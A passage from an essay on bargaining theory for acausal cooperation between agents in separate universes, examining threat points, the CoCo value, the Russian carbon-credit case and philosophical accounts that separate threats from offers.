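Each player can guarantee itself exactly 0, so under the worst-case baseline they would split the largest total, 3, equally. But if the row player plays the top row, it gets 1 more than the column player, whatever the column player does. The threat game therefore gives 2 to the row player and 1 to the column player.

### Nash's extra axioms

Nash also derived the threat-based solution from axioms. Some resemble the conditions behind the original bargaining solution, and two more deal with the choice of no-deal actions. The first is that removing some of a side's possible no-deal actions cannot improve that side's result. The second is that, for each side, there is some way to limit both sides to one no-deal action each without improving that side's result.

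The two axioms imply that Ann gets 12 and Ben gets 8. Suppose first that Ann's only option without a deal is her hostile action. By the second axiom, we can also limit Ben to some single action without improving Ann's result. Whichever action that is, the Nash solution gives her at least 12, so she must have had at least 12 before we limited him. By the first axiom, she cannot do worse when she gets her other options back. The same argument, starting with Ben only able to serve his own values, shows that he gets at least 8. Since they have 20 to divide, Ann gets exactly 12 and Ben exactly 8.

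In Nash's proof, the list of no-deal actions is separate from the outcomes a deal could produce. Treutlein's model has no separate list, so the proof does not apply to it directly, although Treutlein thinks the proof could probably be extended.

### The CoCo value

If the parties can pay each other in a common unit, a simple formula replaces the two-stage game. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a cooperative part, in which both players receive the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The "cooperative-competitive" (CoCo) value adds the results of the two parts. Each player gets half the largest total they could produce together. The first player also gets half the value of a game in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and the second player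 loses the same amount.

For Ann and Ben, half the largest total is 10. In the competitive game, Ann's best option puts her 10 ahead, and Ben's best option cuts her lead by 6, to 4. Half of that lead is 2, which is added to Ann's 10 and subtracted from Ben's, so the CoCo value is again 12 for Ann and 8 for Ben.

Kalai and Kalai's example involves two hot-dog vendors. Each can sell at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If both act selfishly, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first took the beach and the second the airport. In the competitive game, both still choose the beach, and the first vendor is $200 ahead. The CoCo value is therefore $440 and $240, which they can reach if they take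 separate locations and the first pays the second $160. Neither vendor needs a hostile option, so the threat point here is the selfish baseline.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that the solutions of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten all give this division when two players can make such payments. Ann and Ben cannot make them, and they have no common unit for adding their payoffs. The formula works for them only because, on the scales given, their payoffs trade one for one along the stretch that contains the answer. If Ann's hostile option were (5,−15), the CoCo value would be 17 and 3, which no combination of their actions can produce. The threat game would instead give them the corner at (15,5).

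Kohlberg and Neyman extend the formula to any number of players. Each player's value is based on an average, over the groups the player could belong to, of how much each group could threaten everyone else. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves, and the regulator's position is worth 25 per cent of the output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions together are worth 42 per cent, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5 per cent.

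The regulator's share shrinks quickly if refusing approval also hurts the regulator. An expected punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output multiplies the share by (1 − c)², so a punishment worth half the lost output reduces the share from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. Nobody can fine distant agents, so their loss has to come from the hostile action itself, as with the 1 unit that Ann would lose.

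### An incentive to invent harm

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2022) objects that the CoCo value encourages everyone to find nastier ways to hurt each other to get a better deal, even with no intention of using them. A player's share rises by $500 if it acquires an option that it doesn't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid.

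Kalai and Kalai, like Nash, assume that a player never does worse by having more options, and Diffractor traces the problem to this axiom. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If we add a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver sometimes swerve, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

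The same reasoning undermines the first step of the argument that gave Ann 12. Ben might accept 8 if harming him were all Ann could do without a deal, but that doesn't mean he should accept 8 when she could also serve her own values and would do better that way.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by imagining an arbiter who wants the parties to reveal every option that might raise the total. Such an arbiter should at least not punish them for revealing more. But Ann and Ben have no arbiter, and their hostile options don't raise the total. The axiom is therefore plausible for productive options but much less so for destructive ones, and Ann's advantage depends entirely on a destructive option.

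### A deal that is worse than ignoring each other

Ben still gets 2 more from the threat-based deal than the 6 he would get if both agents were selfish. A stronger threat could remove that gain. Treutlein shows this with a game in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
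| Row 1 | (4,4) | (2,5) | (−4,2) |
| Row 2 | (5,2) | (3,3) | (−3,2) |

The row player always does better in row 2, and the column player's best reply is column 2, so the selfish baseline is (3,3). With that baseline, the Nash solution is (4,4). In the threat game, the column player commits to column 3, which lowers its own baseline payoff by 1 and the row player's by 6. The row player can do no better than to stay in row 2, so the threat point is (−3,2).

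Between (2,5) and (4,4), the frontier is the line x + 2y = 12. The product of the gains, (x + 3)(y − 2), is largest on this line at (2.5, 4.75). The row player therefore gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if the players ignored each other. Treutlein gives the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but those figures are the gains over the threat point. Treutlein also assigns the columns to player 1, but the example works only if the row player receives the first payoff.

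Additive values don't prevent this. If Ann's hostile option were (5,−10) instead of (5,−5), the threat point would be (5,−4). Ann would then get 14.5 and Ben 5.5, which is less than the 6 he could have had if neither agent had thought of cooperating.

### Producing waste in order to destroy it

At factories in Russia, changing a baseline for the worse brought in money. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, industrialised countries could earn a credit for each tonne of greenhouse gas (measured in carbon dioxide equivalent) that a project kept out of the atmosphere, and sell that credit to another country. The number of credits depended on how much would supposedly have been emitted without the project.

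Two Russian sites produced a refrigerant and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas. Making the refrigerant creates the gas HFC-23 as waste, and some SF6 escapes during production. Both gases warm the climate thousands of times more than the same mass of carbon dioxide, so burning a small amount earned many carbon credits. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that burning the gases cost less than the credits were worth. A plant could therefore increase its profit by producing more waste and destroying it.

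*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) compared the plants' monitoring data with their earlier records. Two of the three projects at first used accounting rules designed to remove the incentive to make extra waste. In June 2011 they dropped these rules, retroactive to January 2010. Their output of both waste gases jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011. The third project never used such rules, and its waste also rose well above earlier levels.

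Most of the increase came from producing more waste per unit of product, rather than making more of the product. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at one plant rose from 2 to 16.9 per cent of useful production. Kollmuss and colleagues report an estimate that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for the periods without safeguards. They infer that the operators created the extra waste to earn credits. The timing and the higher waste rates make this the most likely explanation, though they are not direct evidence of intent.

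The operators knew the rules, reported figures to auditors and sold credits to buyers, so the case cannot show how agents who never interact would behave. It does show that people may change a baseline when they control it and others pay them to depart from it. Ann would have to do less than the plants, which had to produce the waste before they could claim credit for destroying it. Her hostile action could improve her deal without ever taking place.

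### Having a hostile policy and seeming to have one

Without contact, Ann cannot announce a threat and wait for Ben's answer. She can act only on a prediction that he will refuse, and he can act only on a prediction of what she would do if he refused.

Here, Ben's prediction of what Ann will do if the deal fails is separate from what she would actually do, though an announced threat usually joins the two. His prediction can improve her deal, while actually being hostile leaves her 1 worse off whenever the deal fails. She would do best if Ben expected hostility and she did not mean it, since she would then get 12 with a deal and 6 without one.

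She may have no way to bring this about. If Ben can simulate her accurately, he predicts what she would actually do, so she must have the hostile policy to seem to have it. If he knows only how agents like her usually behave, her own policy doesn't affect his prediction. Becoming hostile would then have its drawbacks without causing her to get a better deal, though it might still be evidence about how agents like her behave. Bluffing may fail too, because an agent who reasons as she does could work out that she would bluff.

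Ann also needs a reason to carry out the threat once she predicts that Ben will refuse. At that point, carrying it out would lower her payoff from 6 to 5 and gain her nothing. Treutlein's first doubt about the threat point is that it assumes agents can commit themselves to such actions, which humans often cannot do credibly.

Diffractor makes the related point that the other side chooses a hostile fallback only because it expects you to give in, and would wish it had committed to something else if deals sometimes failed. Diffractor prefers a fallback in which each side's action is its best response to the other's, which is the selfish baseline when values are additive and there are no ties.

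A commenter on Diffractor's post was uneasy with this argument because of agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses a policy for its overall results and keeps to it even in situations where the policy turns out badly. It could choose hostility to get a better deal, and its losses from carrying out the hostility would matter only in proportion to how often deals fail. This is a good reply as far as Ann's commitment is concerned, but Ben could be updateless too, and adopt a policy of refusing any deal that depends on hostility.

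The same reader suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but acknowledged that no one knows how an avoided conflict would have turned out. Unlike Ann and Ben, people can at least study conflicts that others failed to avoid.

A no-deal outcome can be destructive without any special commitment. In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of 10 euros. If they go to court, they waste 7 euros, and one gets 2 and the other gets 1. Each fights because that is the best response to the other's fighting, and Esteban and Sákovics insist that the modeller must take this outcome as a given fact about the conflict. Ann's hostile action is different, because no underlying conflict between the two universes would lead her to take it.

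### When does the hostile policy pay?

Suppose Ben predicts Ann's policy correctly, and deals either succeed for both agents or fail for both. If Ben accepts the threat point as the baseline, Ann's payoffs are as follows.

| Ann's policy without a deal | Deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 12 | 5 |
| Serve own values | 10 | 6 |

Let p be the chance that there is no deal, and suppose first that her policy doesn't affect it. Hostility gives her 12(1 − p) + 5p, while serving her own values gives her 10(1 − p) + 6p. Hostility is better if 2(1 − p) exceeds p, so p must be below ⅔. An agent who thought deals usually succeed would therefore have a reason to be hostile.

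The result changes if hostility itself makes a deal less likely. If Ben would otherwise make the deal but refuses because he predicts a hostile policy, Ann gets 5 instead of 10. If she is unsure whether he would refuse, and a deal would be certain without hostility, a hostile policy raises her expected payoff only if the chance that it makes him refuse is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. This is far stricter than the limit of two thirds, because a refusal she provokes lowers her payoff by 5, whereas hostility lowers it by only 1 if the deal would have failed anyway.

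Refusing is also a gamble for Ben. If Ann is hostile regardless, he gets 1 by refusing and 8 by giving in. If his policy of refusing leads her to give up hostility, he gets 10. Refusing is the better choice only if he thinks it has more than a 7 in 9 chance of deterring her.

When two parties are in contact, the one who visibly commits first can often make the other give way. Ann and Ben have no shared order of events, so neither commits first, and each is predicting the other's policy, which depends on the other's own prediction. The threat game avoids the question of who gives way by assuming that both will split the gains from whatever baseline the threats create. In effect, Ben cannot refuse to count the threats Ann chooses.

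### Threats between agents who reason alike

Oesterheld argues that cooperation is correlated among similar agents, and threats may be too. If Ann adopts a hostile policy, she should expect agents who reason like her to do the same, and some of them to threaten her.

Suppose that Ben's hostile option is (−5,5), the mirror image of Ann's. If both adopt hostile policies, the baseline is (0,0) and the deal gives them 10 each, the same as from the selfish baseline. But if the deal fails, each gets 0 instead of 6. With a 10 per cent chance of failure that does not depend on their policies, Ann's expected payoffs are as follows.

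| | Ben is hostile | Ben is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is hostile | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Ann is not hostile | 7.3 | 9.6 |

The choice of policies is now a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Ben does, Ann gets more by being hostile, but both do better if neither is hostile than if both are. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's should avoid hostility if the chance that the other will make the same choice is above 87 per cent. If half of all deals failed, the threshold would be 57 per cent. If deals never failed, correlation between their choices could not give Ann a reason to avoid hostility, because two hostile agents would reach the same deal as two peaceful ones.

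So the argument depends on how often deals fail and on how vulnerable an agent is to threats. In the original example, Ann has no reason to fear Ben's hostile option. The argument gives her a reason not to threaten Ben only if she is concerned about other agents who could threaten her as effectively as she can threaten him. It offers less protection to an agent with strong threats and little to fear, and to that agent's victims.

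Treutlein reports a similar argument by Oesterheld about moral advocacy. If people learn from their own decision to promote their values that distant agents with other values are promoting theirs, the efforts may cancel out. Threats are worse in one respect, because they can leave everybody worse off if cooperation fails, which promoting one's values doesn't usually do.

### Could it be rational to give in?

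The deal based on the threat point is a dependency equilibrium even when it gives an agent less than selfish play would. In Treutlein's proof, an agent who departs from the deal expects the other side to carry out its threat. If Ben refuses to do his part, he expects Ann to be hostile and can get at most 1 instead of 8. If Ann refuses, she expects Ben to serve his own values and can get at most 6 instead of 12.

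The same construction always works, because no agent can gain by departing from the deal while the others carry out their threats. Suppose one could. It could then have chosen that departure as its own threat, which would have raised its baseline above what the deal gives it. The Nash solution never gives an agent less than its baseline, so the agent would have got a better deal. Its original threat was therefore not its best one, which contradicts the definition of the threat point.

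In Treutlein's row-and-column game, the row player accepts 2.5 because it believes that refusing would coincide with column 3 and leave it with at most −3. But selfish play at (3,3) is also a dependency equilibrium, so the proof does not show that two agents would have the beliefs that support giving in.

Similarity of reasoning does little to support those beliefs. If Ben reasons his way to refusing the deal and serving his own values, he would naturally infer that Ann, who reasons as he does, is also serving hers. He would need a further reason to expect hostility from her, such as evidence that she has a policy of punishing refusals. Mutual simulation could provide that evidence, because each agent could then see how the other would respond. In ECL, which relies on similarity alone, the selfish pairing seems easier to justify.

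Treutlein has other reasons to doubt that the threat point matters in ECL. Nobody in ECL makes explicit threats to coerce others into a compromise. Treutlein also thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, and so not to measure their gains from a baseline set by someone's commitment to a threat. Treutlein does not rule threats out, since they might be relevant for the same reason that bargaining is, but considers it plausible that they matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining.

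The case for ignoring threats is therefore stronger in ECL than in forms of acausal trade where agents can inspect each other's policies. Even in those forms, Ann benefits from hostility only if Ben is likely enough to concede. Treutlein recommends further study of threat-resistant rules such as Diffractor's ROSE value. Ben can simply refuse coercion only if he can recognise it, which requires some view of what Ann would have done if she had not been trying to influence him.

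## What separates a threat from an offer, and can that settle the baseline?

Most modern writing on the difference between threats and offers starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". On Nozick's account, a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than a baseline, and an offer if it would make them better off. If Ann and Ben could recognise threats without already having a baseline, they could rule threats out and use whatever remained as their disagreement point.

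### Nozick's comparison

The wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat or an offer. Berman (2002) notes in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* that "Unless you x, I will y" is equivalent to "I will refrain from y if and only if you x". Both a robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could say "your money or your life", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*.

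One method is to compare the outcome that the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber is making a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, whereas people who keep their money normally come to no harm. A travel agent is making an offer because a customer who refuses to pay gets no holiday, which is normal for people who don't pay.

Suppose Ben's baseline is the 6 he would get if both agents served their own values. If Ann's policy is to compromise only if he does, his worse outcome is also worth 6, so she is making an offer. If her policy is to be hostile unless he accepts a deal worth 12 to her and 8 to him, his worse outcome is worth 1, so she is making a threat, even though the deal would give him more than 6. Philosophers call such mixtures of threat and offer "throffers", and the method classes them as threats.

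Nozick's full definition of coercion also requires the coercer to communicate the proposal. Ann can't communicate with Ben, so by that definition she can't coerce him. But the comparison with a baseline doesn't depend on communication. If Ben correctly predicts that Ann will be hostile unless he cooperates, he faces the same two outcomes as if she had told him so.

### Expected and required baselines

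Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two readings give different answers in one of his examples. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because the slave can now avoid a beating, but it is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all.

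Ann and Ben face the same ambiguity. If Ann would predictably be hostile without a deal, the expected baseline is (5,1), and a deal that gives Ben 8 is a generous offer. If morality requires her not to be hostile, the baseline is (6,6) and her policy is a threat. So the expected baseline cannot exclude hostility that Ben has correctly predicted, which is the only kind that can affect a deal between agents who never interact.

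Under the expected baseline, ordinary trade can also count as a threat. An ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave would prefer the baseline without beatings, so the owner is making a threat. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed letting them decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so by this test an employer who proposed to fire them for shirking would be coercing them. In Ann and Ben's case, each would most like both universes to serve their own values, which would be worth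 16 to either of them, but their payoffs can't add up to more than 20.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses the moral baseline throughout. In his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but they could still reasonably refuse to commit murder.

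Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the objections to such moralised accounts. One is that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, even if the order is legitimate. Critics also say that these accounts are circular and reverse the order of explanation. If an act must be wrong before it counts as coercion, calling it coercion can't explain why it is wrong.

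The last objection is especially awkward in bargaining. Suppose Ben says that Ann's hostility is a threat because he is entitled to at least 6. He has to show that he has this entitlement before he can call her hostility a threat, but once he has shown it, he already has his baseline and doesn't need the word "threat".

### The circle

Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* (2016) makes the dependence on a default explicit. An extorter can leave a default situation alone or make a demand backed by a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong calls this extortion under four conditions:

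- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The last condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining, in which each side implicitly threatens to walk away. A buyer who walks away only returns the seller to the default.

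Whether a threat counts as extortion depends on the default. Suppose Ann will be hostile unless she gets 12 and Ben gets 8. If the default is (6,6), this isn't extortion, because surrendering gives Ben 2 more than the default does. If the default is the deal at (10,10), all four conditions for extortion hold. But with that default, Ann would also be an extorter if she demanded the same 12 and only threatened to withhold her help. If Ben refused, he would get 6, which is less than the default, and Ann would get less than the 10 she could have settled for.

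Armstrong traces many real disputes to disagreements about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. In a dispute over pay cuts, a union may see the company's long-standing pay as the default, while the managers see the default as whatever keeps the company profitable.

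Another of Armstrong's examples is closer to Ann and Ben's case. Two people, one with water and one with food, will both die unless they trade. If the default is that both die, each can demand a great deal without making the other worse off than the default. If the default is that they trade at least enough to survive, the same demands look like extortion. Armstrong asks whether something that will never realistically happen can be a default. That doubt applies to the selfish baseline if Ann and Ben are sure to cooperate.

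The argument is therefore circular, because Ben needs a default to show that Ann's hostility is a threat, but he wanted to identify threats to find the default. In a later essay, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong repeats that extortion and trade offers differ little apart from the default point.

Ben needs a test for sorting acts that does not already assume the answer. It should give a sensible result for Ann's hostile option (5,−5), for Ann merely withholding help by choosing (6,0), and for the option (−4, 6.01) that Ben might take for his own sake although it harms Ann. The game of Chicken is a harder case. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

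| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | (3,3) | (1,5) |
| First driver goes straight | (5,1) | (0,0) |

The game of Chicken can't arise between agents with additive values, because each driver's best move depends on what the other does. It can arise between agents in separate universes if their values aren't additive. In the earlier example of the mathematical library, Ann and Ben each want a copy to survive somewhere but would rather the other preserved it, so refusing to preserve a copy is much like driving straight.

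### Would she do it to a rock?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, separates threats from trade by asking what an agent would do if its opponent were a rock. His example is the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs that can read each other's code. Each program can cooperate, defect or press a "Nuke" button that makes both lose 100.

An older post, *Blackmail nukes and the prisoners dilemma*, credits him with this way of modelling blackmail and describes a baron who blackmails a countess. The baron defects if she cooperates and nukes her if she does anything else. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, she gets 0 by cooperating and −100 otherwise, so she cooperates and he gets 4.

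On the responsiveness test, an act is a threat if it harms the other side and the agent would not choose it if the other side could not respond. If the countess were a rock that always defected, the baron would get 1 by defecting and −100 by nuking. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), points out that pressing the button would then be pointless. The baron would plan to nuke the countess only because he predicts that she will give in.

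The philosopher Grant Lamond came close to the same idea in 1996. He argued that the distinctive wrong of coercive threats is proposing to do something "because it is unwelcome to the recipient". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one needs no special justification to seat a social rival between two bores at dinner. That objection is about when a threat is wrong, but Ben only needs to know which acts to leave out of the baseline.

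Agents in sealed universes can't react to each other's actions, so Ben can respond to Ann only if his choice depends on a prediction of hers, or varies with hers because they reason alike. If Ben didn't respond in either way, Ann would serve her own values. Her hostile option is therefore a threat, since it would lower her payoff by 1 and gain her nothing. Withholding help isn't a threat, because she would do that anyway. Ben's harmful option isn't a threat either, because he prefers it by 0.01 whatever Ann does.

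Each agent's default is what it would do when facing a rock, which gives (6,6). Ann would neither threaten a rock nor compromise with one, so the test has to consider how a departure from her default affects Ben. It is a threat if it harms him and an offer if it helps him. This removes the circularity, but only by adopting the selfish baseline, which still gives Ben about 2 for dropping a harmful option that he prefers by only 0.01.

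In Chicken, whether going straight is a threat depends on what each driver expects the other to do. Going straight is the better choice if the other driver's chance of going straight is below two thirds, and swerving is better if it is above. The first driver can say, "I would go straight anyway, because I expect you to swerve. You would go straight only to make me give way." The second can say the same and be equally justified. They can't settle which of them is right without first agreeing on what each should expect from the other, which is the default they were trying to find.

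A similar problem can occur even with additive values if the agents choose policies instead of single acts. Suppose Ann's policy is to be hostile unless Ben accepts a payoff of 8. Ben loses nothing by serving his own values if he treats her act as fixed, but if he treats her policy as fixed, refusing the deal lowers his payoff from 8 to 1 and hers from 12 to 5. He would have no reason to refuse if she couldn't respond to his policy, so his refusal also counts as a threat. The test is clearest in ECL as Treutlein models it, where each agent makes a single choice, and less clear when agents simulate each other's policies.

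The 2025 post raises a different objection to Yudkowsky. A threatener might reasonably nuke rocks to convince other victims that turning themselves into rocks won't protect them. The post compares the result to Hawk/Dove, another name for Chicken, with the threatener as a rock that always plays Hawk.

We can meet this objection by assuming that nobody anywhere could respond, which makes nuking a rock pointless again. The objection applies even in sealed universes, where no other victim could watch the rock being nuked, because a victim who can predict the threatener's policy doesn't need to watch. The stricter test requires Ben to know more about Ann, because he has to know how she would act with no audience at all.

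### What belongs to whom

Another option is to settle first what belongs to each agent, then define a threat as a proposal to trespass on what belongs to another. Andrew Critch's essay series *Boundaries* (2022) takes this approach, and so in effect does Wertheimer, who treats threats as proposals to violate rights. Because what belongs to each agent is settled before the bargain, nobody has to ask what Ann would do if Ben couldn't respond.

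The most obvious assignment gives each civilisation its own universe. John Locke allowed people to own the land they had worked provided that "enough, and as good" remained for others. Ann meets that condition because she can't use up anything in Ben's universe, but she can't trespass there either. Her hostile option is something she does in her own universe, such as creating things Ben abhors, so under this assignment it would not count as a threat. Neither would withholding help or Ben's harmful option. Physical boundaries are useful between neighbours because neighbours can cross them, but agents in sealed universes affect each other only by doing things the other cares about.

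Ann and Ben could instead each have a right not to be made worse off by anything the other does than if the other did not exist. David Zimmerman proposed a similar baseline in 1981 for judging job offers. Suppose an employer stops a starving person on an island from building a boat, and also offers that person a tiny wage. The wage is better than starvation, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because he compares it with what the person would have had if the employer had not interfered.

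Under this assignment, Ann's hostile option is a trespass, but withholding help isn't. Ben's harmful option is also a trespass, even though he means no harm, so he can't demand anything in return for giving it up. The assignment handles both of these acts sensibly, but it applies very broadly. If Ben loved music that Ann hated, she would have a claim against his playing it in a universe she will never visit. The assignment also brings back the non-existence baseline, including the need to decide what an empty universe is worth.

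This assignment fails in Chicken. A driver alone on the road would go straight and get 5. If both drivers are entitled to 5, each violates the other's entitlement, and no outcome gives them more than 6 in total. Real drivers rely on a right of way. If the uphill driver has priority, the default is that the downhill driver swerves, so a downhill driver who goes straight is making a threat.

A right of way works because both drivers know it. Armstrong thinks that defaults often come from such norms, and that having a default matters more than having exactly the right one, since people adjust once they know what it is. Ann and Ben have no way to learn a shared norm. Each might independently arrive at a simple rule such as "serve your own universe", but two identical drivers can't work out by reasoning which of them should swerve.

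The agents could also look at what a hostile act does to those it directly affects. If Ann mistreated people Ben cares about, she would violate their rights whatever Ben thought, but she wouldn't violate anyone's rights by playing music he hates. Humans may find this the most natural way to distinguish threats from offers. But it requires the agents to agree on much of morality, and ECL is supposed to offer gains to agents whose values differ.

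### Refusing what one would regret inviting

Ben could also ignore what Ann would otherwise do and consider only his own policy. In the passage about the rock, Yudkowsky says that an agent benefits from being able to respond to trade offers that leave both sides better off, but not from being able to respond to threats. Ben can therefore compare what he would get if others expected him to give in with what he would get if they expected him to refuse. He should refuse if he would do better when others expect him to.

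The table applies this comparison to the four acts, assuming that whoever might act predicts the recipient's policy and chooses the best reply to it. All payoffs are the recipient's.

| Act | Recipient gives way | Recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is hostile unless she gets 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Ann withholds help unless Ben compromises | 10 | 6 |
| Ben takes his harmful option unless Ann pays | 7.995 | 2 |
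| The other driver goes straight | 1 | 5 |

Ben should refuse to reward Ann's hostility, because his willingness to give in is her only reason for it. He should respond to her conditional help, because otherwise she would serve her own values and he would get 6. Ann should compensate Ben for giving up his harmful option, because he would take it even if he knew she would never compensate him. The responsiveness test gives the same results, but here Ben and Ann reach them without first deciding what the default is.

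In Chicken, however, if both drivers act on this comparison, neither swerves and both get 0, because each expected the other to adapt. The same can happen with Ann's hostility, because she can make the comparison too. If Ben adapts to her, she gets 12 by being known to persist and 10 by being known to give up. If she persists and he refuses, they end up at (5,1). Ben's policy of refusing works only if Ann's choice depends on his more than his depends on hers, and calling her the threatener doesn't establish that.

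A driver could refuse to give way only part of the time. Going straight is worth 5 to the other driver if it succeeds and 0 if they crash, while each gets 3 if both swerve. By giving way slightly less than three times in five, a driver would make going straight worth slightly less than 3 to an opponent who would otherwise have swerved. This removes the incentive to insist, with less risk of a crash than refusing every time. But using 3 as the threshold assumes that each driver is entitled to expect mutual swerving. A driver who claimed the right of way would use a different figure, so the calculation still depends on the choice of default.

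Isolation also weakens the idea that giving in to a threat invites it. If Ann can't simulate Ben and knows only how agents like him tend to reason, his refusal matters only as evidence of that tendency. If his refusal tells him little about what she expected, he has less reason to think that giving in would have invited the threat.

### An agent that enjoys the harm

The analysis so far takes the agents' tastes as given. Suppose Ann's civilisation changes its descendants so that they enjoy the hostile option, which is now worth (6.01,−5) instead of (5,−5). They would choose it even if Ben could not respond to anything they did, so it is no longer a threat under the responsiveness test. The baseline becomes (6.01,1), and the Nash solution gives them 12.505 and Ben 7.495. That is half a unit more than Ann could get by threatening him. The deal doesn't use the hostile option, so it is also worth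 12.505 by the civilisation's original values.

One repair is to apply the test to the change in tastes itself. The founders wouldn't have made that change if nobody could respond, since by their own values it would have left them worse off by 1, with no benefit. The new taste is therefore a threat made one step earlier. Ben then has to treat two civilisations with the same options and tastes differently, depending on how they acquired those tastes. He can't observe their histories, so he can only estimate how common each kind of history is.

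Whether Ben should adopt a policy of refusal also depends on that estimate. Suppose some civilisations have the taste regardless, and the rest would acquire it only if they expected partners to comply. If Ben always complies, he gets 7.495. If he never complies, he gets 1 from the first group and 10 from the second, because the second group would not acquire the taste. Refusing is better on average if fewer than about 28 per cent of civilisations have the taste regardless.

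The other approaches don't require this estimate. If each agent has a right not to be made worse off by the other's existence, the baseline is (6.01, 6) and they get about 10 each, because Ann's enjoyment doesn't entitle her to harm Ben. Lamond's criterion would still catch descendants who enjoy the option because Ben hates it, but not those who had come to like it for some other reason.

Agents can also acquire such habits without anyone planning it. Armstrong imagines a photographer who happens to photograph an adulterous couple and charges them to suppress the picture. The photographer may never have meant to find couples, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, which leaves only those who work where couples meet. None of them set out to extort anyone, but they are still there because their victims pay.

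This kind of selection can't operate between sealed universes. A photographer's income keeps the photographer in business, but nothing Ben does can help Ann's civilisation survive or spread, because the two don't interact even after they have decided. Armstrong (2019) calls this *"fully" acausal trade*. So if Ann's civilisation has its tastes because of the concessions that distant agents will make, somebody must have foreseen those concessions.

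A civilisation might still come to like causing harm because this intimidates neighbours in its own universe, and then keep that preference when it deals with Ben. If we apply the responsiveness test by supposing only that Ben could not respond, the civilisation is not threatening him, and he gets 7.495. If we suppose that nobody could ever have responded, as we must to deal with the threatener who nukes rocks, the civilisation would not have developed the preference, so it counts as threatening Ben, and he gets 10.

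## Can the split be made independent of the baseline?

Ann and Ben would not have to agree on a baseline if they could divide the gains without one. Some rules try to do this by putting both agents' utilities on a common scale and maximising the total. Diffractor's ROSE value, proposed in 2022, is instead based on how much each agent could gain by compensating the other for cooperating.

### Rescaling utilities and adding them up

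Agents get the full gains from cooperation only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, so choosing a deal means choosing the weights. Oesterheld suggested weights that give every agent's utilities the same variance across the possible outcomes. This method needs no baseline, because adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs leaves their variance unchanged. Treutlein notes that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord support the method for combining votes, because under strong assumptions of ignorance it makes all voters equally likely to change the result.

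Treutlein's counterexample has two players with additive values. The table shows what each option contributes to player 1 and then to player 2.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's options | (0,−3) | (−1,0) |
| Player 2's options | (0,3) | (−3,2) |

Without a deal, both choose option A and get (0,0). Player 1 could switch to option B, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and raise player 2's by 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because its option B is worse for both. If all four combinations count equally, the two players' payoffs have the same variance, so the rule maximises the sum of their payoffs. It selects (−1,3), which leaves player 1 worse off than it would be without a deal.

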